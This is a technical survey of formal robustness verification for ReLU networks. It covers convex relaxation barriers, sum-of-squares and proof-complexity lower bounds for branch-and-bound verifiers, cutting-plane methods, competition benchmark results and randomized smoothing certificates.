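By 2019 there were many fast verifiers, and it was unclear how much better they could become. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues put the ones based on linear programming into a single framework and showed that, for ReLU networks, none of them can prove more than a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation at every unit, with the tightest ranges the relaxation can provide. The same limit applies to the several verifiers that work with the dual problem. The framework does not cover randomized smoothing, which certifies by random sampling.

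They then computed the limit itself. This took two linear programs to find the range of each unit, and the experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. For comparison, they ran a standard attack and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit. The table gives their results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained in three ways on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Where the exact solver ran out of time on some images, the table gives the robust error as a range.

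| Training | ε | Ordinary error | Robust error, exact solver | Upper bound, best triangle relaxation | Upper bound, fast approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To suit a relaxation | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the second row, the exact solver certified about 66% of the images and the best relaxation about 38%. At least 27% of the images were therefore robust but could not be certified by any verifier in the framework. The extra computing improved on the fast approximation by only about ten percentage points.

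Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest radius each method could certify, using ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. On MNIST, for networks not trained to suit a relaxation, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Some of this gap may be due to the attack used, since a better one might have found smaller perturbations.

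The barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU as a function of its weighted sum alone. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), avoided it by relaxing each unit as a function of all its inputs. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1, the output of the unit max(0, x₁ − x₂) cannot exceed x₁ or 1 − x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the second limit forces the output to be 0, whereas the triangle relaxation allows values up to ½. A unit with many inputs may need exponentially many such inequalities, but a linear-time algorithm finds one that a proposed solution violates, so the solver adds only those it needs. In their experiments, even a fast version of the method verified more inputs than the best possible triangle-based verifier.

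### Functions that no network makes exact

These failures might be due to the way a network computes its function, since the example f is only a complicated way of writing zero. Perhaps every function has some network on which a simple relaxation is exact.

Interval bounds cannot always prove robustness, even when we are free to choose the network. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, labelled no, yes and no. A network with one hidden layer can classify them robustly at every radius below 1, but there is no ReLU network for which interval bounds prove this at all those radii. Any network this robust must, by continuity, have a score of zero at −1 and 1. They prove that if a network takes the same value at two points, the interval bounds on some interval strictly between them include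 that value. So at some radius below 1, the bounds around the point 0 include a score of zero, and the certificate fails.

They prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer at a fixed radius α. If points are 2 apart and their labels alternate, interval bounds cannot certify that any such network classifies 2/α + 5 of them (rounded up) robustly. At radius 0.5, nine points are too many to certify. The network needs more units each time its score changes direction, and although the slopes of these units cancel in the score, their interval widths add up.

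The triangle relaxation does better on functions of one variable. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable, such as |x|, can be computed by a ReLU network for which the triangle relaxation is exact. This does not extend to two variables, because no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has an exact triangle relaxation on every box.

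The proof starts from an arbitrary network that computes max(x, y). Because the network has finitely many linear pieces, some point on the diagonal x = y has a neighbourhood where units switch only along the diagonal. In a small box around that point, one can merge all the units into the single one in y + max(0, x − y) without loosening the relaxation. After rescaling the box to the unit square, the triangle relaxation allows an output of y + (x − y + 1)/2, which is 3/2 at (1, 1). The true maximum is 1, which is easy to find because the function increases in both variables and so reaches its maximum at the upper corner.

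These theorems rule out exact bounds but not very good ones. In the last example, the error on a box of side s is s/2. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, some network has interval bounds that are correct to within that tolerance on all boxes. So for any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, interval bounds can certify some network for the three points. Mirman and colleagues use their results to explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but the three-point theorem is too weak to explain a gap at a fixed radius. The theorem for one hidden layer does apply at a fixed radius, but it doesn't cover deeper networks.

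### Relaxing many units together

A verifier can also relax several units jointly. In the example f, the triple (x, p, q) moves in straight lines from (−1, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0) and on to (1, 1, 0). The smallest convex region containing this path is the triangle with those three corners. Since f is zero at all three, it is zero on the whole triangle, and the joint relaxation is exact without any split.

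In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove that joint relaxation is not exact in general, even if the verifier uses the smallest convex region around each entire layer. In their example, two ReLU units map a square of inputs to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes that extend to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network takes the units' outputs, u₁ and u₂, and computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which has a minimum of 1 on this set. But any convex region that contains both spike tips also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the value is 0. The relaxation of the later layers cannot remove that point because it does not refer back to the input.

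Increasing the weights can make this error arbitrarily large, and Mao and colleagues show that the same is true of the relative error. Relaxing several consecutive layers jointly doesn't help if each group covers only a fixed fraction of the layers, such as 99%, because adding enough layers that copy their input prevents the two halves of the example from being in the same group. Relaxing all the layers together would be exact, but finding the required convex region is as hard as the original problem.

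Unlike the NP-hardness results, the theorem of Mao and colleagues does not assume that P ≠ NP, and it covers even relaxations that take exponential time. They also give two ways to make the layer-by-layer method exact:

- *Rewrite the network.* Add units that carry a copy of the input through every layer. The convex region around the last layer then links inputs to outputs directly, and its minimum is the true one. The number of extra units is polynomial, but computing the region may be intractable. No rewriting does the same for the triangle relaxation, as max(x, y) shows.
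- *Split the input.* Divide the perturbation set into convex pieces, each of which stays convex after every layer, and bound each piece separately. The number of pieces needed is never more than the number of on/off patterns that occur in the set, though this can be exponential.

For some functions, much weaker joint relaxations are enough. A relaxation that constrains one ReLU output together with all the inputs to its layer is exact on a network that computes the maximum of any number of variables between 0 and 1.

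### Semidefinite relaxations and sums of squares

The output y = max(0, z) is the only number that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. A semidefinite relaxation keeps the two inequalities and treats the products y² and yz as new variables. It then requires the matrix of all products to be positive semidefinite, which means the square of any linear expression, such as (1 + 2y − z)², must come out non-negative. Standard solvers handle such problems in polynomial time.

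A solution to the basic semidefinite relaxation can describe averages over a mixture of inputs instead of a single input. For f, give x = 1 and x = −1 equal weight, with p = 1 and q = 0 at x = 1, and p = q = 0 at x = −1. This is impossible for the real network, where q is 1 at x = −1. The relaxation allows it because it requires q to be at least −x only on average, and both averages are 0. The average of f over this mixture is 1/2, so the relaxation does no better here than the triangle.

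Multiplying constraints together excludes the mixture. Both p − x and q + x are non-negative, so their product must be too, but its average over the mixture is −1/2. Expanding the brackets and using the facts p² = px and q² = −qx gives

f² + (p − x)(q + x) + pq = 0.

All three terms are non-negative and add up to zero, so each is zero and f = 0. This proof is complete, needs no split into cases, and has no term that multiplies more than two variables.

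The sum-of-squares hierarchy generalises such proofs. A proof of degree d derives a bound by adding up squares and products of constraints, with no term of degree above d. *Machinery for Proving Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds on Certification Problems* (Potechin and Rajendran, 2020) describes the hierarchy as a generic proof system that captures a broad class of algorithms. The hierarchy gets stronger as d grows, but the computation it needs also grows, as n^O(d) for n variables. With 1,000 variables, the table of products has about a thousand rows at degree 2, half a million at degree 4 and 170 million at degree 6.

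*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies when the basic semidefinite certificate is exact. It analyses a variant of the attack problem in which the attacker seeks the input closest to a given point x̂ among those whose output lies within distance ρ of a target ẑ. For one ReLU unit with target 1, the certificate is inexact only if x̂ ≤ 0 and ρ lies between 1/(1 + |x̂|) and 1. For example, with x̂ = −1 and ρ = 0.9, the nearest suitable input is 0.1, at distance 1.1, but the certificate proves only that the distance is at least about 0.75. For one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the certificate is exact when ρ is small compared with every coordinate of the target, the weight matrix is well-conditioned, and x̂ does not produce values too far from the target. It is also exact in the trivial case where the output of x̂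 is already within ρ of the target.

The relaxation is usually no longer exact once a second layer is added. In Zhang's test on a convolutional network for MNIST, it was exact in 100% of cases for the first layer alone and in none for two or more layers. His variant approaches the ordinary attack problem, where the output only has to cross a decision boundary, as ρ grows without bound, and in that limit the relaxation is generally loose.

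### How high the degree must be

For some problems, sum-of-squares proofs provably need a very high degree. Potechin and Rajendran report a 2017 theorem by Pravesh Kothari and colleagues about random constraint problems, in which each constraint restricts a few randomly chosen variables. The theorem applies when some distribution over the assignments that satisfy a single constraint is uniform on every pair of its variables. With high probability, a sum-of-squares proof that the whole problem has no solution then needs degree proportional to the number of variables. 3-SAT meets this condition, because a uniformly random choice among the four ways to make exactly one or all three literals true is such a distribution. Sum-of-squares methods therefore need exponential time to refute random 3-SAT formulas whose number of clauses is a large constant times the number of variables. The bound doesn't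 depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP, but it applies only to this proof system.

There appears to be no published theorem of this kind about robustness queries themselves, but the bound seems to extend to them through the network with four units per clause. When the variables are 0 or 1, each unit's output is a polynomial of degree at most 3 in one clause's variables. Substituting these polynomials into a degree-d certificate of robustness would give a refutation of the formula with degree at most a constant times d. Certificates for networks built from random unsatisfiable formulas would then also need degree proportional to n. Like the hardness theorems, this result would not apply directly to trained networks.

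### Training networks to suit a relaxation

One objection to these limits is that nobody has to certify an arbitrary network. Certified training uses the relaxation to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss over each perturbation set and then minimises this bound, which favours weights for which the bound is tight. Salman and colleagues accept that their barrier is not necessarily a problem for such methods. The last row of their table supports the objection, since the relaxation there overestimates the true robust error by less than three percentage points.

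Training a network to suit the relaxation lowers its ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, ordinary error rose from 2.05% with ordinary training to 4.09% with training for the relaxation at ε = 0.1. With the same method at ε = 0.3, the best relaxation was almost exact, giving an upper bound of 60.17% when the true robust error was 59.85%, but the network misclassified 39% of unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, Mirman and colleagues put the best certified accuracy in 2021 at 60.5%, when the best ordinary accuracy was above 95%. Those two figures come from different networks, so the difference does not measure how much accuracy is lost to certification alone. Some of the loss may come from making a network robust, whether or not its robustness is proved.

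The loosest relaxation, interval bounds, has worked best for training. Baader and colleagues note that the leading methods of 2023 all built on interval bounds, even though these bounds restrict the network severely and reduce its accuracy. The paper cites earlier work that attributes this to optimisation. Bounds from tighter relaxations are hard to minimise step by step because they jump or react too sensitively as the weights change. So training may not find a network with nearly exact interval bounds, even though one exists for every continuous function. Mao and colleagues suggest training with joint relaxations, which can be exact for every piecewise linear function, but they leave practical algorithms to future work.

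## How long a proof of robustness by branch and bound must be

When a relaxation is too loose to settle a query, a verifier can split the query into cases and relax each one separately. After enough splits, every unit is fixed on or off in each case and the relaxation is exact, so branch and bound always reaches an answer. If the network is robust, the finished tree of cases is a proof of robustness. The verifier's running time is at least the length of the shortest such proof, however it chooses which units to split. Proof complexity can therefore give lower bounds on running time without assuming P ≠ NP.

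### Proof systems

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave the standard definition of a proof system in the 1970s. For robustness, a proof system is a polynomial-time algorithm that reads a robustness query and a string and accepts or rejects. It must accept at least one string if the network is robust and none if it is not. The strings it accepts are the proofs. *Stabbing planes* (Beame, Fleming and colleagues, 2018) uses the same definition for unsatisfiable formulas, where a proof is called a refutation.

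Cook and Reckhow proved that some proof system has a polynomially long refutation for every unsatisfiable formula if and only if NP = coNP. Similarly, unless NP = coNP, every proof system has some robust networks with no polynomially long proof of robustness. If some system had such a proof for every robust network, its checking algorithm would put the robustness query in NP. Since the query is coNP-complete, all of coNP would then lie in NP, and the two classes would be equal.

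The theorem doesn't identify these networks, and they may differ from one system to another. To show that a particular network has no short proof, one has to choose a specific system and study its rules.

Resolution is the best-studied proof system for formulas. Its only rule takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and joins what remains of them into a new clause. For example, (a or b) and (not-a or c) together give (b or c). A refutation ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. The formula with all eight three-literal clauses on a, b and c has a refutation with seven steps, of which four eliminate c, two eliminate b and one eliminates a.

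### Short proofs that are hard to find

A network may have a short certificate that no fast algorithm can find. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that this happens for resolution if P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, no algorithm finds a resolution refutation of every unsatisfiable formula in time polynomial in the length of the formula and of its shortest refutation.

The proof turns any formula F into a second formula G, which roughly encodes the claim that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. If F is satisfiable, G is unsatisfiable and has a short refutation, guided by a satisfying assignment of F. If F is unsatisfiable, G has no short refutation and may have none at all. Anyone with a fast method for finding short refutations could run it on G for a limited time and learn whether F is satisfiable.

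Tree-shaped refutations, which use each derived clause only once, are easier to find. In a tree with S leaves, one of the two branches below the root has at most S/2 leaves. A search can try every variable and both of its values with a limit of S/2 leaves until it refutes one branch, then search the other branch with the full limit of S. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi showed in 1996 that this takes time n^O(log S) for n variables, which is only slightly more than polynomial when S is polynomial in n. The same search works for a verifier that splits ReLU units, as long as extra splits never loosen its bounds. But it has little practical use, because with 300 units and a tree of 1,000 leaves, there can be 600 choices at each of ten levels, or about 10²⁸ combinations.

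### A verifier's run as a proof

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is zero everywhere, but the triangle relaxation cannot prove that it stays below 0.3 for x between −1 and 1. Splitting one unit is enough to prove this. If p and q are the outputs of the two units, then f = p − q − x.

- If the first unit is on, then p = x, so f = −q. Since q ≥ 0, f is at most 0.
- If the first unit is off, then p = 0, so f = −q − x. Since q ≥ −x, f is again at most 0.

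Both cases contradict f > 0.3, and the second unit never needs a split. In each case, the contradiction comes from adding up linear constraints. Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem of linear programming, guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an obvious falsehood such as 0 ≥ 1. The multipliers are the proof, and checking them takes only arithmetic.

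Marabou, a verifier from the group behind Reluplex, can record its runs in this form. The proof is a tree in which each inner node splits one ReLU unit and each leaf holds a list of multipliers. In a linear program with d variables, at most d + 1 multipliers need to be non-zero. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses this standard fact to compress such proofs. The bound keeps the proof for a single leaf short, so a long proof must have many leaves or many intermediate steps.

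The intermediate steps are lemmas that narrow the range of a unit. For example, if a unit's output is at most 5, the verifier can lower its limit on the unit's weighted sum from 7 to 5. Marabou stores such lemmas as it goes, whether or not it needs them later. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that removes the unnecessary ones. The algorithm starts from the contradiction at each leaf and traces which lemmas the contradiction depends on. It then checks whether the contradiction would still hold without some of them. In one of the paper's examples, a sum that must be at least 0 comes out at −2. Without a certain lemma it comes out at −1, which is still a contradiction, so the algorithm can remove that lemma.

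On six sets of benchmarks, the best version of the method made proofs 37–82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30–88%, but verification took up to 20% longer. For the collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex was tested on, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to 53,000. On these networks, with a memory limit of 16 GB, the original version proved 82 of 180 properties and ran out of memory on 57. Adding only dependency tracing raised the number proved to 107, and no run exceeded the memory limit.

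The method removes lemmas but keeps every leaf, because a proof has to close all of them. It therefore can't shorten a proof whose tree is already too large. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note that the number of splits may be exponential in the number of units. They propose proving the property for a smaller network, obtained by merging similar units, and adding a separate proof that the smaller network allows everything the original can do. They have not yet tested how much this saves.

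A verifier's answers need checkable proofs because verifiers are complicated programs that usually compute with rounded numbers. On one of the 180 collision-avoidance queries, Marabou sometimes reported an answer whose proof failed the check, probably because of numerical instability. Isac and colleagues also point out that a correct proof covers only an idealised network that computes exactly, whereas the deployed network also rounds its results.

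### A lower bound for splitting

Other verifiers don't write their proofs down, but their runs have a similar structure. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies verifiers by the kind of certificate they produce, such as a bound from a relaxation, or a division of the perturbation set into pieces with a bound for each. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that runs on graphics processors, combines these two.

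Such a run closely resembles DPLL, the oldest systematic method for 3-SAT. DPLL picks a variable, tries both values, and closes a branch when some clause has only false literals. Beame and colleagues explain that a DPLL tree for an unsatisfiable formula is equivalent to a tree-like resolution refutation. Each leaf holds the violated clause, and each split on a variable x corresponds to a resolution step that eliminates x.

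For networks built from formulas, this resemblance leads to an exponential lower bound on the verifier's tree. No published paper appears to prove it, but the argument is short. It uses Soltanalian's network with three literal units and one overflow unit per clause, for an unsatisfiable formula with n variables and m clauses. The alarm threshold can be any number below m/3 that the network never exceeds. Suppose that the verifier

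- splits only literal units,
- computes the range of each unit from the input box and the splits made so far, and
- uses the triangle relaxation for every unit that can still switch.

All literal units switch at ½, so splitting the unit for a variable a decides whether a is at least ½ or at most ½. This also settles every other literal unit that depends on a. Each leaf of the tree therefore corresponds to a partial assignment of true or false to the variables.

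Unit propagation extends a partial assignment. When two literals of a clause are false and the third is unassigned, it sets the third to true. It reaches a contradiction when all three literals of some clause are false. The key claim is that if unit propagation reaches no contradiction from a leaf, the verifier can't close that leaf.

1. *Choose a point.* Carry out all the forced moves. Then set true variables to 1, false ones to 0 and those still open to ½.
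2. *Add up the literal units.* If a variable has not been split, the triangle relaxation allows the unit for a literal with value q to output q/2. Multiplying by the output weight of 2/3 gives q/3. If the variable has been split, the unit is exact, and at q = 0 or 1 it also contributes q/3.
3. *Subtract the overflow.* The relaxation allows the overflow unit to take its true value, which is whatever the three literal contributions add up to beyond 1/3. A clause with literal values q₁, q₂ and q₃ therefore contributes the smaller of (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 and 1/3.
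4. *Compare with the threshold.* Since no forced moves remain and there is no contradiction, every clause has a true literal or at least two open ones. Either way, its literal values add up to at least 1, so it contributes 1/3. The relaxed output is m/3, which is above the threshold.

Unit propagation therefore reaches a contradiction from every leaf of a finished tree. Each forced move can be replaced with an ordinary split in which one branch immediately violates a clause. This turns each leaf into at most n + 1 leaves and the whole tree into a DPLL tree. If the smallest DPLL tree for the formula has R leaves, the verifier's tree needs at least R/(n + 1) leaves.

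For example, the network for the formula with all eight clauses on a, b and c has a maximum output of 7/3, and the alarm threshold is 5/2. If the verifier splits only a, every clause still has a true literal or two open ones, so the relaxation gives 8/3, which is above the threshold, and neither branch closes. If it also splits b, each branch has two clauses with only c open, one requiring c to be true and the other requiring it to be false. When a and b are true, these two clauses together contribute at most 1/3 and the other six at most 2, so the bound is 7/3, which is below the threshold. The same holds in the other three branches, so all four leaves close. No tree with fewer leaves works, because a leaf can close only after at least two variables have been split.

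Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that almost all large random formulas are hard for resolution. Their result applies when the clauses are chosen at random and the number of clauses per variable is fixed at any value above about 5.6. With probability approaching 1 as n grows, such a formula is unsatisfiable and every resolution refutation of it has at least (1 + ε)ⁿ steps, where the constant ε > 0 depends on that ratio. The verifier's tree for the corresponding network must then also be exponentially large. This conclusion doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture.

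The maximum output of these networks can be well below the alarm threshold. With 250 clauses per variable, a counting argument shows that in almost every random formula, every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. For 1,000 variables, the true maximum output is then at most 75,000, but the relaxation gives 83,333 at any leaf where propagation finds no contradiction. A threshold of 79,000 therefore leaves the network robust by a wide margin. But ε becomes very small at such high ratios, so the bound guarantees a large tree only when the number of variables is very large.

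### What the bound covers

The argument also covers verifiers with weaker relaxations, since these can't close a leaf that the triangle relaxation leaves open. One example is β-CROWN, an algorithm in α,β-CROWN. It computes bounds layer by layer instead of solving linear programs, which is faster but somewhat less accurate.

Splitting overflow units doesn't help either. At the point chosen in the proof, the literal values of every clause add up to at least 1, the threshold at which its overflow unit switches on. The proof can therefore follow the "on" branch at each overflow split and keep the point available. An open variable can also be set to 0 or 1 while all the others are ½, and the literals of every clause still add up to at least 1, so these splits don't narrow the variable's range.

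A verifier can avoid the bound by using information that the argument excludes. For example, it could assume that the alarm goes off and work backwards to narrow the ranges of the units. Marabou derives some of its lemmas this way, so the argument doesn't apply to it without further work. The argument also doesn't cover relaxations that treat several units together, or splits of an input at points other than ½.

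The networks are also artificial, like those in the hardness theorems, and a trained network may have a small tree even if it has many more units.

### Remembering closed branches

A simple tree search does not record why a branch closed, so it may repeat the same reasoning in other branches. Modern SAT solvers avoid this by *clause learning*. When a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the solver stores a new clause that excludes the combination of values responsible. It can use that clause in any later branch, so the resulting proof is no longer a tree. Some formulas have short resolution refutations, but all their tree-like refutations are exponentially large.

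Verifiers can do the same with on/off states. If a branch closes when units 3 and 8 are both off, no counterexample has both off. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that saves these combinations to prune later searches.

Storing conflicts still doesn't avoid exponential length on the clause networks if the verifier uses them only to fix the states of further literal units. By the same argument as before, whenever a branch closes, unit propagation must reach a contradiction from the original and stored clauses. At most n resolution steps then derive the new conflict. A run that stores N conflicts therefore becomes an ordinary resolution refutation with about N × n steps, and Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem applies to ordinary refutations as well as to trees.

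The translation also works in the other direction if the threshold is between (m − 1)/3 and m/3. Switching off a clause's three literal units lowers the relaxed output to (m − 1)/3 and closes the branch, so the verifier can recover each clause of the formula. It can also simulate each resolution step by propagation. Atserias and Müller's theorem therefore applies here, so unless P = NP, no such verifier can always find a proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one.

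### Cutting planes

Clauses are a clumsy way to count. Suppose that at most one of three pigeons can sit in a hole, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 or 0 depending on whether each pigeon is there. The rules for pairs are

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1,  x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1,  x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.

Adding the three inequalities and dividing by 2 gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.5. Since the left side is a whole number, it is at most 1. This excludes the point (½, ½, ½), which satisfies all three original inequalities. *Cutting planes* is the proof system that allows such steps. Each line of a proof is a linear inequality with integer coefficients. The rules allow adding inequalities, multiplying them by positive integers, and dividing them by a common factor of the coefficients and then rounding the constant.

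Counting this way gives a short proof that pigeons can't each have their own hole when there is one more pigeon than holes. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution proofs of the same fact must be exponentially long.

Some verifiers use cutting planes as well as splits. For each unit that can switch, they add a variable z that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Allowing fractional values of z gives the triangle relaxation. A cut is an extra inequality that removes some fractional solutions but keeps every solution with whole-number z. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which takes its cuts from a general-purpose solver for integer programs. The solver runs with its branching turned off and produces cuts on CPUs while GPUs run the branch and bound. GCP-CROWN can use cuts that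 involve units from any combination of layers. It verified twice as many instances of one benchmark as the winner of the 2021 verification competition had.

The general-purpose solver is too slow for large networks. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, obtain cuts from the search itself. If a branch closes with units 1 and 3 both off, their method, BICCOS, adds the cut z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1. This cut is useless in the rest of the same tree, because every other branch already has unit 1 or unit 3 on. BICCOS therefore drops some of the splits and checks whether the branch still closes. If it does, the resulting cut is stronger and can help in other branches. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees before the main search and shares the cuts among them.

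Each of these cuts is a linear inequality equivalent to a clause. At the point used in the lower-bound argument, the open variables and their z values are all ½, so any clause with two open literals is satisfied as an inequality. Zhou and colleagues also merge cuts, for example combining z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 and z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0 into z₁ ≤ 0, but this is a resolution step in different notation. The exponential lower bound on the clause networks therefore still holds with BICCOS's own cuts, under the same conditions on splits and ranges.

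Cuts that can express counting arguments can, in principle, avoid exponentially long proofs. For example, one can rewrite the pigeonhole problem with three literals per clause and build a network from it. A verifier limited to resolution needs exponentially many steps to certify this network, whereas one that can add and round arbitrary cuts can recover the clauses and finish with a short cutting-planes proof. This does not show that an actual solver would find the right cuts.

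### Stabbing planes

Beame and colleagues introduced stabbing planes, a proof system that extends the splits instead of the cuts. DPLL splits on a single variable, into the cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1. Stabbing planes can split on any linear inequality with integer coefficients, for example into x + y ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 2. The strip between the two cases contains no whole-number points, so it can be discarded. A branch closes when its inequalities have no solution even in fractions, and a list of Farkas multipliers proves this, as in Marabou's trees.

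Stabbing planes can imitate any cutting-planes proof with at most a polynomial increase in length. It also has fairly short refutations of the Tseitin formulas, which state contradictory parity conditions on the edges of a graph and are hard for resolution. The paper "Stabbing Planes" proposed it as a better model than cutting planes for designing solvers, since good heuristics seem easier to invent for splitting than for choosing which inequalities to combine.

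It is also harder to prove lower bounds for stronger proof systems. Pavel Pudlák proved the first exponential lower bounds for unrestricted cutting planes in 1997, using formulas about cliques and colourings of graphs. In 2017 two groups extended these bounds to random formulas whose clauses have about log n literals, but the case of three literals per clause still appears to be open. For stabbing planes, Beame and colleagues were able to bound only the depth of the tree, not its size, in 2018. Noah Fleming and colleagues proved exponential bounds in 2021 for proofs with moderately sized coefficients, and Max Gläser and Marc Pfetsch later proved a nearly exponential bound without restricting the coefficients.

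| Verifier's method | Related proof system | Hard formulas | Does the bound carry over to clause networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits only (β-CROWN) | Tree-like resolution | Random 3-SAT | Yes, by the argument above |
| Splits and stored conflicts (including BICCOS's own cuts) | Resolution | Random 3-SAT | Yes, by the same argument |
| Splits and cuts from an integer-programming solver (GCP-CROWN) | Cutting planes and stronger systems | Clique-colouring formulas | Not shown |
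| Splits on arbitrary inequalities | Stabbing planes | Clique-colouring formulas | Not shown |

The last two bounds don't transfer directly because they concern inequalities whose variables are all 0 or 1. A verifier's cuts can also involve the inputs and the outputs of units, which take fractional values, and solvers have special rounding rules for inequalities that mix the two kinds of variable. A proof that uses these rules might be shorter than any proof about the formula alone.

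### Results on competition benchmarks

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives an idea of how large the trees are in practice. α,β-CROWN won it in 2022 and 2024, and its 2024 version included BICCOS. Zhou and colleagues ran three of α,β-CROWN's algorithms on benchmarks from past competitions. The table gives the number of instances each algorithm verified and an upper limit on the number any method could verify.

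| Benchmark | Splits only (β-CROWN) | With solver's cuts (GCP-CROWN) | With BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval21 (2022) | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| cifar100 (2024) | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet (2024) | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

The last two benchmarks include networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, and BICCOS needed about 13 seconds on average for each. Proofs for many trained networks can evidently be quick even though the worst case is exponential.

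On cifar100, 43 of the possible 168 instances stayed unverified even with BICCOS. Some may have a counterexample that no attack has found. Others may be robust but have only very large trees, or may have a small tree that the verifier's heuristics missed. The scores can't distinguish these cases, and no lower bound on tree size is known for any of these networks.

Cuts help on some trained networks. On a small image classifier trained to resist attacks, β-CROWN certified 47.5% of the test images, GCP-CROWN 49% and BICCOS 54.5%, while at most 65% could be robust. BICCOS gained the most even though its cuts are only clauses. The worst-case advantage of cutting planes over resolution is therefore a poor guide to which cuts work best in practice, where finding useful cuts quickly seems to matter more.

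Verifiers that write checkable proofs can handle only much smaller networks. Isac and colleagues tested every VNN-COMP benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou ran reasonably well, and the largest network had seven layers of 250 units. On a 2025 competition benchmark with 12 networks of 65 to 198 units, this version answered 11 of the 12 queries and ran out of memory on the other. For networks with millions of parameters, users mostly have to trust the verifier's code. They have reason to be cautious, because Zhou and colleagues list tools wrongly declaring instances safe as one possible explanation for gaps in their comparison.

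## Certificates by random sampling and arguments weaker than proof

Branch and bound can certify some networks with millions of parameters, but on others the tree of cases grows too large. Randomized smoothing avoids this search by certifying a different classifier, which outputs the network's most common prediction on many noisy copies of the input. Its certificates have a small probability of being false.

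### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. To find g(x), add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x and take the class that f is most likely to return. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer at every point whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

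R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size.

The reason is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose f answers "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies of x and "dog" on the rest. An attacker who moves x by a distance δ moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. The share of "cat" falls most if the "dog" region consists of the points whose probability grows by the largest factor. For Gaussian noise, this factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the move, so the worst "dog" region is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Since 90% of the original cloud lies on the "cat" side, the boundary is 1.28σ from x. After the move, the share of "cat" is Φ(1.28 − δ/σ), which is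 61% for δ = σ and reaches one half at δ = 1.28σ. The formula gives the same radius, because Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28.

The radius R is the best possible given only the two probabilities, because if f has exactly this flat boundary, its smoothed version changes its answer just beyond R. A larger certificate would need more information about f. Earlier derivations, including one based on differential privacy, gave smaller radii. *Position* (2025) still rates the worst-case analysis as the best performing.

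### How far sampling reaches

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their algorithm picks the likely top class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then uses 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound L on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001. It uses 1 − L as the upper bound on p_B, which gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(L), and it abstains if L is not above one half.

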